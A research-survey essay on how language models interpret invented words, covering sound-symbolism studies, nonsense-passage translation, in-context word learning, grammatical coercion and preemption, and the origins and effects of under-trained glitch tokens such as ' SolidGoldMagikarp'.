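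Alper and Averbuch-Elor earlier reported a strong effect in CLIP. Their method compared pseudowords with real adjectives inside the model, so it may have detected patterns in English vocabulary. When Iida and Funakura repeated it with Japanese models, they didn't find the effect, although Japanese speakers do match "bouba" to round shapes and "kiki" to spiky ones. The sound *p* counts as spiky in these experiments, but it often appears in Japanese words for round things, such as *pocha-pocha* ("chubby").

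Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, tested many qualities besides shape. They invented 2,930 two-syllable words and asked four models that accept text and audio to choose which of two qualities, such as "sharp" or "round" and "fast" or "slow", suited each word. They worked out the correct answers from the average scores people had given each type of speech sound in an earlier study, not from ratings of the words themselves.

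Averaged across the models, scores were above the 0.50 baseline for 13 of the 19 pairs. This is fairly weak evidence, because a model that guessed would beat the baseline on about half the pairs, and if the pairs were independent, it would beat it on 13 or more about 8% of the time. The models did well on some pairs, including "sharp" and "round". They did better with recordings than with written words for size and speed, but worse for shape and beauty, so they may have relied more on spelling than on sound, at least for shape.

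Jeong and colleagues also compared the models' scores on each pair with those of human participants. The highest correlation was 0.58, for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni. This model therefore tended to do well on the same qualities as people, but it may not have given the same answers about individual words.

The clearest sign of memorisation comes from *Hearing Like Humans?* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that process speech directly. Given recordings of "bouba" and "kiki" along with a round and a pointed shape, Gemini 3.5 Flash made the expected match every time, in all ten languages analysed. People matched "bouba" to the round shape 81% of the time and "kiki" to the pointed one 62% of the time.

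The researchers then had eight models rate 536 less familiar pseudowords from 1 to 7, once for how rounded they sounded and once for how pointed. They combined the two ratings into one score:

roundness = (rounded + (8 − pointed)) / 2

Gemini's scores correlated with people's at only 0.39. The best model, Qwen3-Omni, reached 0.47, and three models showed no significant relation. People's average ratings were much more consistent, with a reliability of 0.84. If Gemini judged the roundness of sounds as people do, it should have done better on the ordinary pseudowords. Tsai and colleagues think it probably recognised the two famous words.

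Tsai and colleagues also found that simple response biases can look like sound symbolism. MiniCPM-o 4.5 called "bouba" rounded 90% of the time, as people tend to, but it also called "kiki" rounded 84% of the time. In the matching task, Gemma 4 always chose whichever shape came first. Researchers could mistake these biases for real associations if they tested only one word or always listed the options in the same order.

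The models did worse with sound than with shape. Their ratings of shapes, made without any audio, correlated with people's at 0.94 to 0.97. For spoken words, people relied most on spectral tilt, the balance of a sound's energy between low and high frequencies. None of the models relied on it to a similar degree.

### Words made up by a model

Researchers can also test whether models and people share associations by having a model invent the words. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a description of a fictional South American tribe whose words sound like what they mean, then had it generate 68 of those words. For "movement", it generated "looana", and its output included the explanation that long vowels and flowing consonants suit the idea.

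The researchers then showed 672 Czech and German speakers two real words and two invented ones, and asked them to match each invented word with a real one. Guessing would be right half the time, but people were right 66% to 73% of the time, depending on their language and the language of the request to GPT-4. In an earlier experiment with the same meanings, Czech speakers had scored only 57% to 61% on real words from Turkish, Japanese and Hindi. GPT-4's words must therefore have contained clues to their meaning that people could use.

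GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than people on the same task, scoring between 75% and 82%. Claude did at least as well as GPT-4, so the result doesn't depend on a model recognising words it invented. Length was one of the most important clues for both models. They tended to match short invented words with short real ones, and GPT-4's explanations sometimes included this reason. A model can succeed by using length without associating any particular sound with a meaning. People also used length, along with similarities in sound.

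### Names

In English, women's names end in a vowel sound more often than men's. Cai and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT and Vicuna apply this pattern to names they have never seen. They asked the models to complete sentences such as "Although Pelcra was sick..." or "Although Pelcrad was sick..." and counted how often the models continued with "she" or "her".

ChatGPT used a feminine pronoun for 71% of the names ending in a vowel and 25% of those ending in a consonant. Vicuna used mostly masculine pronouns, but the difference was just as clear, with feminine pronouns for 40% and 2% of the names. *MacBehaviour* (2024), which introduces software for running such experiments, describes the same pattern in GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna with names such as "Corla" and "Corlak".

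This is the clearest case of a model drawing a human-like conclusion from the form of an invented word. The models had no access to the sound of the names, so they must have learned the pattern from spelling. Some results may also reflect resemblance to real names. For example, "Corla" is one letter away from "Carla".

Models also connect the look of a name with a culture or genre. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) had models invent languages and name them. The models gave languages written in the Latin alphabet names that would suit a fantasy novel, such as "Althar", and gave those written in Cyrillic names like "Krylovik". Here the models chose names to fit a description rather than working out a description from a name.

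A model that associates the name "Pelcra" with women may not associate it with kindness or cruelty. Joosse and colleagues found that fastText vectors could predict whether people thought a fictional character's name sounded good or evil, but fastText is much simpler than a chat model, so the result may not hold for chat models. Some models produced hostile text in response to one glitch token, but this doesn't settle the question either, because that string was a single barely trained token, whereas a name like "Pelcra" usually consists of several well-trained ones.

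### Memory, resemblance and letters

A model could get a perfect score on "bouba" and "kiki" by memorising examples, but memorisation can't explain the results on valence. Gatti and colleagues published their ratings in 2024, years after GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa were released, so these models can't have learned them. The formula that predicted the ratings was also fitted using only real words.

Resemblance to a particular real word, as "toutured" resembles "tortured", doesn't explain much of the valence result either. The models agreed with people about as well on the 309 pseudowords without such a close neighbour. Llama's agreement went from 0.41 to 0.39, and M-BERT's rose slightly. More distant resemblances could still have played a part, as they may have with "crilollering".

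Letter statistics are harder to rule out. Letter counts and Llama's embeddings correlate equally with people's ratings on the full set, but each could predict a different part of the ratings. Combining the two would show whether the embeddings improve on letter counts alone. The results for the most negative pseudowords suggest that they might. Another test would compare pseudowords that contain the same letters in a different order, which a formula based on letter counts can't tell apart.

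Even if models rely on letter statistics, the tone they assign may still match people's intuitions. The letter formula is based on which letters tend to appear in pleasant and unpleasant real words. When close neighbours were absent, it predicted human ratings better than any model did, so people may be responding to the same patterns. The models' embeddings may capture these patterns less well because they encode spelling incompletely, as Sato and Sasano found for GPT-2.

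The first valence experiment averages the embeddings, so it measures what the pieces contribute, not the tone the model gives the whole word when generating text. A more direct comparison would be to give a chat model the same sets of six pseudowords that people saw and ask it to pick the most positive and most negative.

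## How much meaning can the surrounding text supply?

No one has learned a meaning for "lorp" or "molp", but a reader can still infer something about them from the sentence "he lorped it on the molp". "Lorped" ends in *-ed* and stands between "he" and "it", so it is probably something a male did to an object. "Molp" follows "the", which makes it a noun, and "on" suggests a surface or perhaps a vehicle. The preschool children who chose different pictures for "a sib" and "some sib" used the same kind of grammatical clue. Grammar alone leaves many possibilities open, from putting a cup on a table to reading a book on a train.

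Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, use this sentence to show how context narrows the options. If an earlier clause mentions leaving a car, "it" probably refers to the car. Knowledge of the world then makes "he parked it on the street" a good guess, because people usually park a car before they walk away from it, often on a street. Grammar would equally allow "he painted it on the ceiling".

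Models seem to analyse the structure of sentences containing nonsense words much as they analyse ordinary ones. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) identified neurons (individual units inside a model) that affect the model's judgements of whether English sentences are grammatical. Many of the same neurons also affected these judgements when the sentences contained nonsense words.

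### Translating passages of nonsense

Lupyan and Yang tested how much meaning survives when nearly all the content words (nouns, verbs and so on) are nonsense. They kept the word order, small words such as "the" and "with", and endings such as *-ing* and *-ed*. They replaced each content word with a random nonsense string, using the same string for that word throughout the passage. The strings followed English spelling patterns but did not look like real words. One passage began "At the ghybe of the swuint, we are haiveed to Wourge Phrear-gwurr", and the translation began "At the start of the story, we meet a man, Chow".

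A companion paper, *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), uses 150 passages of 250 words each, from fiction, podcast transcripts, and film and television scripts. To score a translation, the researchers used an OpenAI program to turn the original and the translation into one vector each, then measured how similar the two vectors were. Identical texts score 1.

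The mean score was 0.59, against a baseline of 0.43. Unpublished texts, which the models can't have seen in training, scored 0.61, while matched texts that were in the training data scored 0.69. Memory therefore helps, but it can't explain the whole result. The only text a model recovered completely was an excerpt from *Great Expectations*, in which it turned "Strizz" back into "Pirrip", the narrator's family name. The grammar couldn't have supplied that name, so the model must have recognised the book.

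These averages are hard to interpret because all three fall between 0.30 and 0.70. Lupyan and Yang say that their measure works as expected outside this range. Within it, a translation that captures the gist but misses many details can score the same as one that gets the gist wrong and some details right.

In one of the paper's examples, the original sentence describes "the little pasture in which the old mare was grazing". Given only the nonsense version, a model wrote about "the small room in which the woman was pacing", which scored 0.37. With more of the passage as context, it wrote about "the kind of place where the young person was playing", which scored 0.64. The second version is closer in mood and setting, but it has no horse and no pasture. A single sentence's score isn't strictly comparable with the 0.59 average for whole passages, but the example suggests that text scoring 0.59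 can leave out a great deal of the original.

More context generally improved the translations. Individual words were also easier to recover if the original word was common, if the model had translated the rest of the passage well, and, to a lesser extent, if the word occurred several times.

Lupyan and Yang also tried five variants of the procedure. Four lowered the scores, and the researchers conclude that the models rely partly on cues such as capital letters and punctuation. The fifth replaced every content word with BLANK, so the model could no longer tell which gaps had held the same word, but the average score did not differ significantly from the standard version's.

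The individual BLANK results varied more widely. Some texts became impossible to recover, while others came out much better than before. On average, though, the strings added nothing measurable, so the surrounding text supplied the meaning. Two effects may have cancelled out, since the BLANKs remove useful information about repeated words but also remove nonsense strings that might be misleading.

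The surrounding text can give a missing word a specific meaning. In one passage, researchers replaced "wife" in "my wife and I" with "BLANK". Models consistently translated "BLANK" as "partner" or "spouse", and not as "friend" or "dog", although all four words fit the grammar. When the researchers put "my BLANK and I" into a nonsense passage about training a dog, "dog" appeared as a translation.

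### Which models can do it, and can people?

Base models failed at this task, and smaller models mostly failed too. The successes came from *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lupyan and Yang link the ability to extensive initial training, but base models have had that training too, so it can't be enough on its own. Writing out steps may let a model try a guess such as "this is about football" and check it against the rest of the passage. Base models may also fail because they continue the nonsense instead of following the instruction to translate it.

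The result doesn't show that every model infers this much when it reads an unfamiliar word, because GPT-2 and the other models in the earlier valence experiments had no chance to work through a passage in writing.

Lupyan and Yang call the models' performance "clearly superhuman", but they didn't give people the same task. They base the comparison on the impression that readers can't make sense of these passages. That impression is probably right for a first reading, but we can't infer from it how much a motivated person could work out with an hour and a pencil.

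The only human result they report comes from a 2019 study by De Luca and Lupyan. Adults read a children's story of about 600 words in which nonsense replaced many of the words, including "stronk" for "cricket". They read it once and couldn't look back. On a multiple-choice question, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", compared with 0% of people who hadn't read the story.

This shows that people can extract some meaning from such a text, but it doesn't measure the gap between people and models, because choosing a category for one word is much easier than translating a whole passage. The 0% is also surprising, since people guessing at random should sometimes have been right. Something about the word or the other options must have steered them away from insects, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of reading the story.

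### Learning a word within a prompt

Sometimes the text defines a new word. In 2020 the developers of GPT-3 gave it definitions of invented words, and it wrote plausible sentences using those words. Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues point out in *WinoDict* (2022) that this evaluation was purely qualitative, and they built a test with right and wrong answers.

Their starting point was a type of puzzle in which one word determines what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. Eisenschlos and colleagues replaced the deciding word with an invented one, such as "plested", and added a definition. They scored each answer by comparing two probabilities:

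score = ln P(y | x, o₁) − ln P(y | x, o₂)

Here x is the text before the pronoun, o₁ and o₂ are the two things the pronoun could refer to, and y is the rest of the sentence followed by the definition. If o₁ is the correct referent, the model gets the item right when the score is positive.

The best model, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, correctly answered 78.6% of the invented-word items from the older of two puzzle collections after five worked examples. It scored 95.6% with the original words. Ten volunteers scored 91.7% on the invented words with no examples. Without the definition, PaLM's score fell to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the invented words alone did not reveal the answers.

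A synonym worked better than a definition and raised the score to 88.4%. PaLM did slightly worse when the researchers gave a new definition to an existing word, perhaps because the old meaning interfered. The number of tokens in an invented word had no clear effect on accuracy, so the way the tokenizer splits a word seems to matter little when the prompt explicitly defines it, at least for PaLM.

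A harder task is to learn a word from examples of its use. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, trained models to do this with a method called Minnow. They collected sentences that share a word, such as "ski" in "Susie learned to ski last winter", and replaced it with a placeholder token, using the same token for every word. The model had to predict a new sentence containing the missing word from the first few examples. Because training covered thousands of words, the model couldn't store a single meaning in the placeholder and had to infer the meaning from the text each time.

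In a test on words that had been held back, each model received four example sentences for each of four words and had to decide which word belonged in a new sentence. Small models that had trained on roughly as much language as a child hears in a year chose correctly 72% or 77% of the time, depending on the training text, compared with 25% for guessing. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which had trained on far more text, scored 71% and 78% on the same tests.

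Minnow also raised Llama 3's own accuracy on one set of words from 78% to 87%. A model could get some of these right by matching topics, so Wang and colleagues added a test in which the example and the new sentence were unrelated. The model saw one sentence for each of two words, such as a noun and a verb, and had to choose which word fitted the new sentence. Minnow raised accuracy on this test from 64% to 83%.

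The researchers achieved this by adjusting only the embeddings of two special tokens, the placeholder and a separator between sentences. Both embeddings started at the average of all the others. The rest of Llama 3 stayed the same, so it must already have contained most of what it needed to infer a word's meaning from context. The untrained Llama 3 was given the pseudoword "dax" instead of the placeholder, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may have inferred a meaning from the form of that word. Part of the gain may therefore come from removing "dax".

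A model can infer a meaning that is close but incomplete. A model trained with Minnow was given a sentence about a disappointed seller and an antique watch, and it defined the missing word as "a thing that is not genuine or authentic". The word was "swiz", which means a deception, so the definition leaves out the intent to deceive.

A model can also learn new words by using them. *The Gostak*, a text adventure from 2001, uses English grammar with an invented vocabulary, and players have to discover the commands themselves. Models without web access could not define words from the game when Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas asked them to. After ten minutes of play, one model correctly defined "dape" as a valid command, which it could infer from the game's reply "That's not a dape I recognise". Many of its other definitions, such as "to interact with or trigger something", were vague enough to fit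 almost any verb in a game.

Newer work also gives models rules instead of example sentences. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described fictional languages with unusual rules to several models. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. The one base model in the study, a version of Llama, showed weaker effects. The models also drifted from the rules toward more familiar ways of writing, so habits from training can weaken the effect of an instruction about a new language.

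Another approach is to store a new word's meaning in its embedding instead of supplying it through the surrounding text. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, researchers froze a Gemma 3 model and trained only the embedding of a new word, "~concept", on very short answers. They then asked the model for synonyms of the word to find out whether it behaved like an ordinary word or just switched on a style.

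### When grammar forces a new reading

English speakers readily turn nouns into verbs. In "please coffee the graduate students", "coffee" has to mean something like "give coffee to", because the sentence needs a verb there. Linguists use the term *coercion* for cases like this, where a word's position forces a reading it doesn't normally have.

*Verbing Weirds Language (Models)* (Mortensen, Izrailevitch and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on words in unusual positions, including 49 invented words such as "theord". The 3,069 prompts included questions such as "If I asked you to day it, do I want you to day it?" GPT-4 was almost perfect on most types of question. Models did about as well with invented words as with real words in the wrong grammatical role, and larger models weren't consistently better.

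A model can answer these questions just by following the structure of the sentence, because the answer is "yes" whatever "day" means. The results show that an unfamiliar verb doesn't disrupt this reasoning, but not that the model gave the verb a meaning.

Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing meaning. They established an invented noun, "glempkit", as a container by describing someone corking it and lifting it by the rim. The next sentence was "Then he sipped the glempkit". Since a container can't be sipped, the word now has to refer to its contents, as in "I drank the bottle". The alternative was a similar passage that established a "tropmir" as a substance and ended with someone chipping it, as if it were a container.

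Two human annotators preferred the sipped container in 94% of the 60 pairs. Qwen3-32B gave it the higher probability in 85%. GPT-5.4 chose it in 75% and GPT-4o-mini in 60%, while some smaller models were near 50%. To prefer "sipped the glempkit", a model has to connect corks and rims with containers, and containers with drinks. But the two passages in each pair also differ in their verbs and other details, so the preference may not come entirely from the new reading of the noun.

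### Learning from what never occurs

People also learn which combinations to avoid. English speakers say "the sleeping cat" but not "the asleep cat", although the meaning is clear. One explanation, *statistical preemption*, is that someone who keeps hearing "the cat that is asleep" instead of "the asleep cat" eventually concludes that English doesn't allow the shorter form. People extend this restriction to invented adjectives such as "asneld", which resemble "asleep" and "afraid".

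Bonial and colleagues tested whether models do the same. They compared adjectives of this type with others of similar meaning and measured how often each type came before the noun. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Boyd and Goldberg.

| Adjective placed before the noun | People | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, like "asleep" | 20% | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| Real, like "sleeping" | 78% | 95% | 97.5% |
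| Invented, like "asneld" | 62% | 75% | 80% |
| Invented, like "blelming" | 88% | 65% | 85% |

Both models avoided "the asleep cat", but with invented adjectives the restriction nearly vanished in GPT-4o-mini and reversed in GPT-5.4. When the researchers asked directly which invented adjectives belonged with "asleep", frontier models almost always answered correctly, but they didn't follow the pattern when choosing a sentence. The comparison with people is only approximate, because people produced their own sentences and the models chose between two.

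A similar experiment with invented verbs gave a less extreme result. English allows "Sarah sold her sister the document", but "Sarah dragged her sister the document" sounds odd. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o-mini partly extended this restriction to new verbs whose context suggested dragging or carrying, but most of the other models showed little or no effect. Bonial and colleagues suggest that restrictions are easier to extend when they follow from meaning.

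In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested real verbs and reached the opposite conclusion about preemption. They measured how much lower a probability a model assigned to an unusual form, such as "donated the library the books", than to the normal "donated the books to the library". Across 80 verbs, the results from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 correlated with human judgements at 0.79. The difference was larger for verbs with one dominant alternative form than for equally common verbs without one, as preemption predicts.

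Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, object to this measure. The gap between two forms can grow because the normal form becomes more expected, even if the unusual one is no less acceptable to the model. They trained small models on conversations between children and caregivers and measured only the unusual form, such as "Tom laughed me". They removed sentences like "Tom made me laugh" from one version of the training text, and the same number of other sentences with "laugh" from another.

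"Tom laughed me" became less probable without competing sentences such as "Tom made me laugh". It should have become more probable if models learned by preemption, which means ruling out one phrasing because another is used in its place. Models may learn from verbs such as "boil", which allow both "made it boil" and "boiled it", to treat "made me laugh" as evidence for "laughed me". Removing the competing sentences for all verbs at once produced a weak effect in the predicted direction.

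The studies agree that models can avoid unusual forms of words they know, but not on how the models learned to do so. A model has never seen an invented word used, so it has to carry over a restriction from similar words, and the results for "asneld" suggest that even large models often don't.

### A confident reading for any string

Every nonsense string in Lupyan and Yang's passages stood for a real word, so it had a correct translation. An invented word or a random username may not have one. A model can still use the surrounding text to produce a reading that fits the sentence, and readers can't tell from a fluent reading alone whether there was a meaning to recover.

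Even when an input has a correct meaning, a model's interpretation can sound plausible but get the details wrong. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas gave OpenAI's o3 a nonsense version of a Reddit post that asked whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. The model produced a coherent post about whether MSG was safe to eat in the United States, and someone who saw only that version would have had no reason to doubt it. When they restored a single word, "Netherlands", the model wrote about Dutch smoked beef instead, which was much closer to the original.

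Tone can change too. A sports article originally mentioned a player's seven years of "relative mediocrity". Gemini 2.5 Pro changed this to "steady growth", which fits an article about a successful player equally well but reverses the judgement.

Examples of a word's use can lead to the same kind of error. A model trained with Minnow was given a few sentences about the Hittites with the name removed, and correctly inferred that the missing word named an ancient people. But it then wrote a sentence crediting their alchemists with popularising the ouroboros, the symbol of a snake eating its tail, although the earliest known example is Egyptian.

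A model may also draw on a famous association when the text gives it few other clues. *on the limits of trusting your pragmatics* describes an informal trial of twelve models, using prompts in a little-known language that a linguist invented in 1982. All twelve misidentified the language as Navajo or as something from the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. One wrote 400 words interpreting "shub" as a reference to Shub-Niggurath, a Lovecraft deity.

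If a model calls "brogmub" a monster in the middle of a horror story, that meaning is more likely to come from the story than from the word. Replacing "brogmub" with another invented word would test this, and the BLANK experiment suggests that a plain gap could also work.

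## Why do barely trained tokens make models behave erratically?

An under-trained token gives a model much less information than the well-trained pieces of an invented word like "brogmub" do. In early 2023, under-trained tokens led OpenAI's models to misspell short strings, replace them with unrelated words, reply that they hadn't heard the question, and sometimes insult the user.

ChatGPT appeared to have been fixed by 14 February 2023, and the other models in the early experiments are now several generations old.

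### How the tokens came to light

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, trace the discovery to an attempt to group the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used *k-means*, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Many of the groups contained words with related meanings.

The researchers looked up the token nearest to each group's centre to see what the group was about. The same few strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These had nothing to do with the words in the groups, and most weren't members of the group whose centre they were nearest to. The researchers learned little from web searches, so they tried ChatGPT, which wrote "distribute" when they asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp".

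*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* describes the search for more such tokens. The researchers asked davinci-instruct-beta, an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand. They then asked ChatGPT to copy those tokens in lists of 50, and 374 still caused trouble.

They described 241 of the 374 tokens as "merely confused". These were mostly word fragments, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT turned into "website". Similarly, GPT-3 spelled "earance" as "appearance". They called the other 133 "truly weird", but had no exact rule for separating the two groups.

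### Where the strings came from

Many of the strings come from websites whose text shaped the tokenizer but was scarce in the models' training text, according to *Anomalous tokens might disproportionately affect complex*. One source was r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per post. " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", " Smartstocks" and " Adinida" were the usernames of prolific counters, some of whom had posted tens of thousands of numbers. A username that appears this often can get its own token. But posts containing only a number are of little use for training a model, so developers have good reason to leave them out of its training text.

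Other strings came from games. "UCHIJ" appears in Minecraft crash reports, and " Mechdragon" and " Leilan" come from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and "inventoryQuantity" look like labels from an online shop's code.

*Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* reports how rare such tokens are in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. "ÛÛ" appeared in only 3 of its 20,610 files, and "cffffcc", part of a World of Warcraft colour code, appeared in none. Faulty text conversion produces long runs of "ÃÂ", which the catalogue traced to a few old comments on archive.org. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) had repeatedly merged this pair with itself, producing separate tokens for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 copies.

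However, rarity doesn't explain every weird token on the list. The token ".[" was listed even though it appeared in 20,604 of the files, mostly before footnote numbers copied from Wikipedia.

BPE can also create a rare token from common text. To build " TheNitromeFan" (token 42090), it first had to build " TheNitrome" (token 42089). The shorter token stays in the vocabulary, but the tokenizer uses the longer one wherever the full username appears. Land and Bartolo found leftover fragments like this in many models.

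Land and Bartolo provide the best evidence that under-trained tokens come from a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were both trained on the Pile, but GPT-J reused GPT-2's tokenizer, while GPT-NeoX used a new one built from the Pile. Land and Bartolo took the 2% of each vocabulary they most suspected of being under-trained and tested it with prompts that should make a model repeat a token. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. They confirmed 200 such tokens in GPT-J and only 10 in GPT-NeoX. OLMo, which reused the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but trained on different text, had 178.

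Researchers could inspect the text used to train the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a model for writing code. A single document containing a very long variable name had produced several under-trained tokens, and a list of Wordle solutions had produced others.

### What training does to an absent token

Training adjusts a token's embedding **e** at each step according to a rule that, in simplified form, is

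**e** ← (1 − ηλ) **e** − η**g**

The learning rate η sets the size of each adjustment. The *gradient* **g** describes how the prediction error would change if **e** changed slightly. The weight decay λ shrinks the numbers a little at every step, which discourages very large values.

If the token doesn't occur in the current batch of text, its embedding plays no part in any prediction. Changing it would make no difference to the error, so **g** is zero and only the shrinking remains. For a token that never occurs, the embedding after N steps is

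**e**_N = (1 − ηλ)^N **e**₀ ≈ exp(−ηλN) **e**₀

where **e**₀ is its random starting value. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, ηλ is 0.00001. After 300,000 steps, the embedding has shrunk to exp(−3), or about 5% of its original length, and still points in the same random direction. Without weight decay, it stays exactly where it started.

Land and Bartolo found that models differ as this account predicts. The first version of OLMo applied no weight decay, and the embeddings of its unused tokens did not shrink to zero. Version 1.7 applied decay to the embeddings, and those of its unused tokens were close to zero. GPT-NeoX and the related Pythia models shrink only the embeddings of tokens in the current batch, so the embeddings of their unused tokens stay far from zero.

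OLMo's training text is public, so the researchers could check how often each token occurred in it. In version 1.7, tokens with shorter embeddings had generally occurred less often. When the researchers ran their repetition prompts on nearly the whole vocabulary, 191 tokens failed. Testing only the 2% with the most suspicious embeddings had already found 175.

A model also needs a vector for each token on the output side. To calculate the score of token i, it multiplies the final vector **h** by that token's output vector **u**_i:

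z_i = **h** · **u**_i

The softmax turns these scores into probabilities p_i, and training penalises the model by −ln p for the correct token. The gradient for each output vector is then

(p_i − y_i) **h**

where y_i is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. Training moves **u**_i in the opposite direction, so the correct token's output vector moves towards **h** and all the others move away from it.

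An absent token is never the correct next token, so every prediction moves its output vector away from **h** by an amount proportional to the token's probability. At the start of training that probability is about 1/50,257, or 0.00002, so each push is tiny, and the pushes weaken as the probability falls. But they accumulate over billions of predictions. All absent tokens receive nearly the same pushes, so their output vectors move in a shared direction, which Land and Bartolo use to find these tokens.

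To repeat a token, the model has to recognise it from its embedding and then use its output vector to give it the highest score. If a token was absent from the training data, its embedding carries almost no information about it, and training has adjusted its output vector to make it improbable.

### When one vector serves both purposes

Some models, including GPT-2, save space by using the same table for embeddings and output vectors. In these models, the row for a token absent from the training data can't stay near its starting value, because every training step adjusts it to lower the token's score. These adjustments don't make the row useful as an input, but the model still receives it as one when a user types the token's string.

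GPT-J has two separate tables, so the embeddings of tokens absent from its training data can stay close to their starting values or shrink towards zero. Most of the strange replies came from GPT-3, and OpenAI hasn't released its weights. The claim that GPT-3 also has two tables comes from a forum comment citing private correspondence with someone who worked on it. Because this is hearsay, nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence which version of the account applies to GPT-3.

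Rumbelow and Watkins measured how far each token was from the centroid in the three models whose embeddings they could inspect. The fragment " TheNitrome" appears in all three sets of results:

| Model | Tables | Distance of " TheNitrome" from the centroid | Average distance of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | One | 1.54 | 3.39 |
| GPT-2 XL | One | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| GPT-J | Two | 0.06 | 1.00 |

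GPT-J fits the two-table account well. Its 28 tokens closest to the centroid, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", are all at distances between 0.061 and 0.065 from it. Embeddings that had shrunk to nearly the same point would produce this pattern, but so could very small random starting values.

The GPT-2 models are harder to explain because, although both use a single table, many of the strange tokens are unusually close to the centroid in the small model and unusually far from it in the largest. Even in GPT-2 small, two of the strange tokens, "soDeliveryDate" and "inventoryQuantity", are among the farthest from the centroid. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that the embeddings may have started with different values in different models, and propose checking saved copies from earlier in training.

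The output pushes explain why absent tokens should end up close to one another, but they don't determine where that cluster lies relative to the centroid. Closeness to the centroid is therefore a useful sign of an under-trained token in some models but misleading in others.

### Is the string simply too unfamiliar?

A model might fail to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" just because the string is strange. Rumbelow and Watkins tested this by showing the three models several examples of a string followed by an exact copy, then giving them a new string to copy. They used 85 of the anomalous tokens, 100 English words and 100 strings of random letters and digits.

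| Model | Anomalous tokens repeated | Words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

GPT-J copied every nonsense string but only a fifth of the anomalous tokens, so the novelty of a string doesn't explain the failures. A random string such as "x7Qp2" may never have occurred in training, but the tokenizer cuts it into short pieces that did, and the model can copy those one by one. Training to follow requests can't have caused the failures either, because all three models are base models.

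GPT-2 XL did much better than the other two models, and it was also the one whose anomalous tokens lay far from the centroid. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that being close to the centroid makes a token harder to repeat. Three models are too few to establish this, especially since they differ in other ways. For example, GPT-J was trained on different text from GPT-2 and may have seen these tokens less often.

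In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3, about the game studio Nitrome twice, changing the tokens but almost nothing else. With a space in "The Nitrome", the tokenizer split the studio's name into *Nit* and *rome*, and the model answered correctly. Without the space, "TheNitrome" became one token, and the model wrote about curry dishes.

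### What the models did instead

When Rumbelow and Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat anomalous tokens, many of its answers were evasive, such as "I can't hear you" or "You are not authorized to access this information." Others replaced the token with a different word. " DevOnline" became "dog", and "InstoreAndOnline" became "Institute" or "Instruction", which begin with the same letters. About 15% of the answers contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" that the model could repeat normally. The researchers never found out why. A few answers were insulting or ominous, and the token " petertodd" became notorious for producing them.

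Li and colleagues looked for such failures on a larger scale, testing seven models that used three different tokenizers. The models included GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2. The researchers asked each model to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and give its length. They counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks, and found 7,895 in total.

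They sorted the wrong answers into five types. The table gives the percentages for the repetition task in three of the models.

| Response | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misspelling of the token | 12.8% | 1.9% | 27.3% |
| A different word or string | 9.7% | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| A refusal | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Repeating the request or asking for clarification | 24.4% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
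| Random characters | 53.2% | 72.4% | 29.7% |

Text-davinci-003 misspelled "cloneembedreportprint" as "clonenetesla", and GPT-3.5 replaced " davidjl", part of another counter's username, with "justice". On average, the models' replies to glitch tokens were more than three times as long as their replies to normal tokens.

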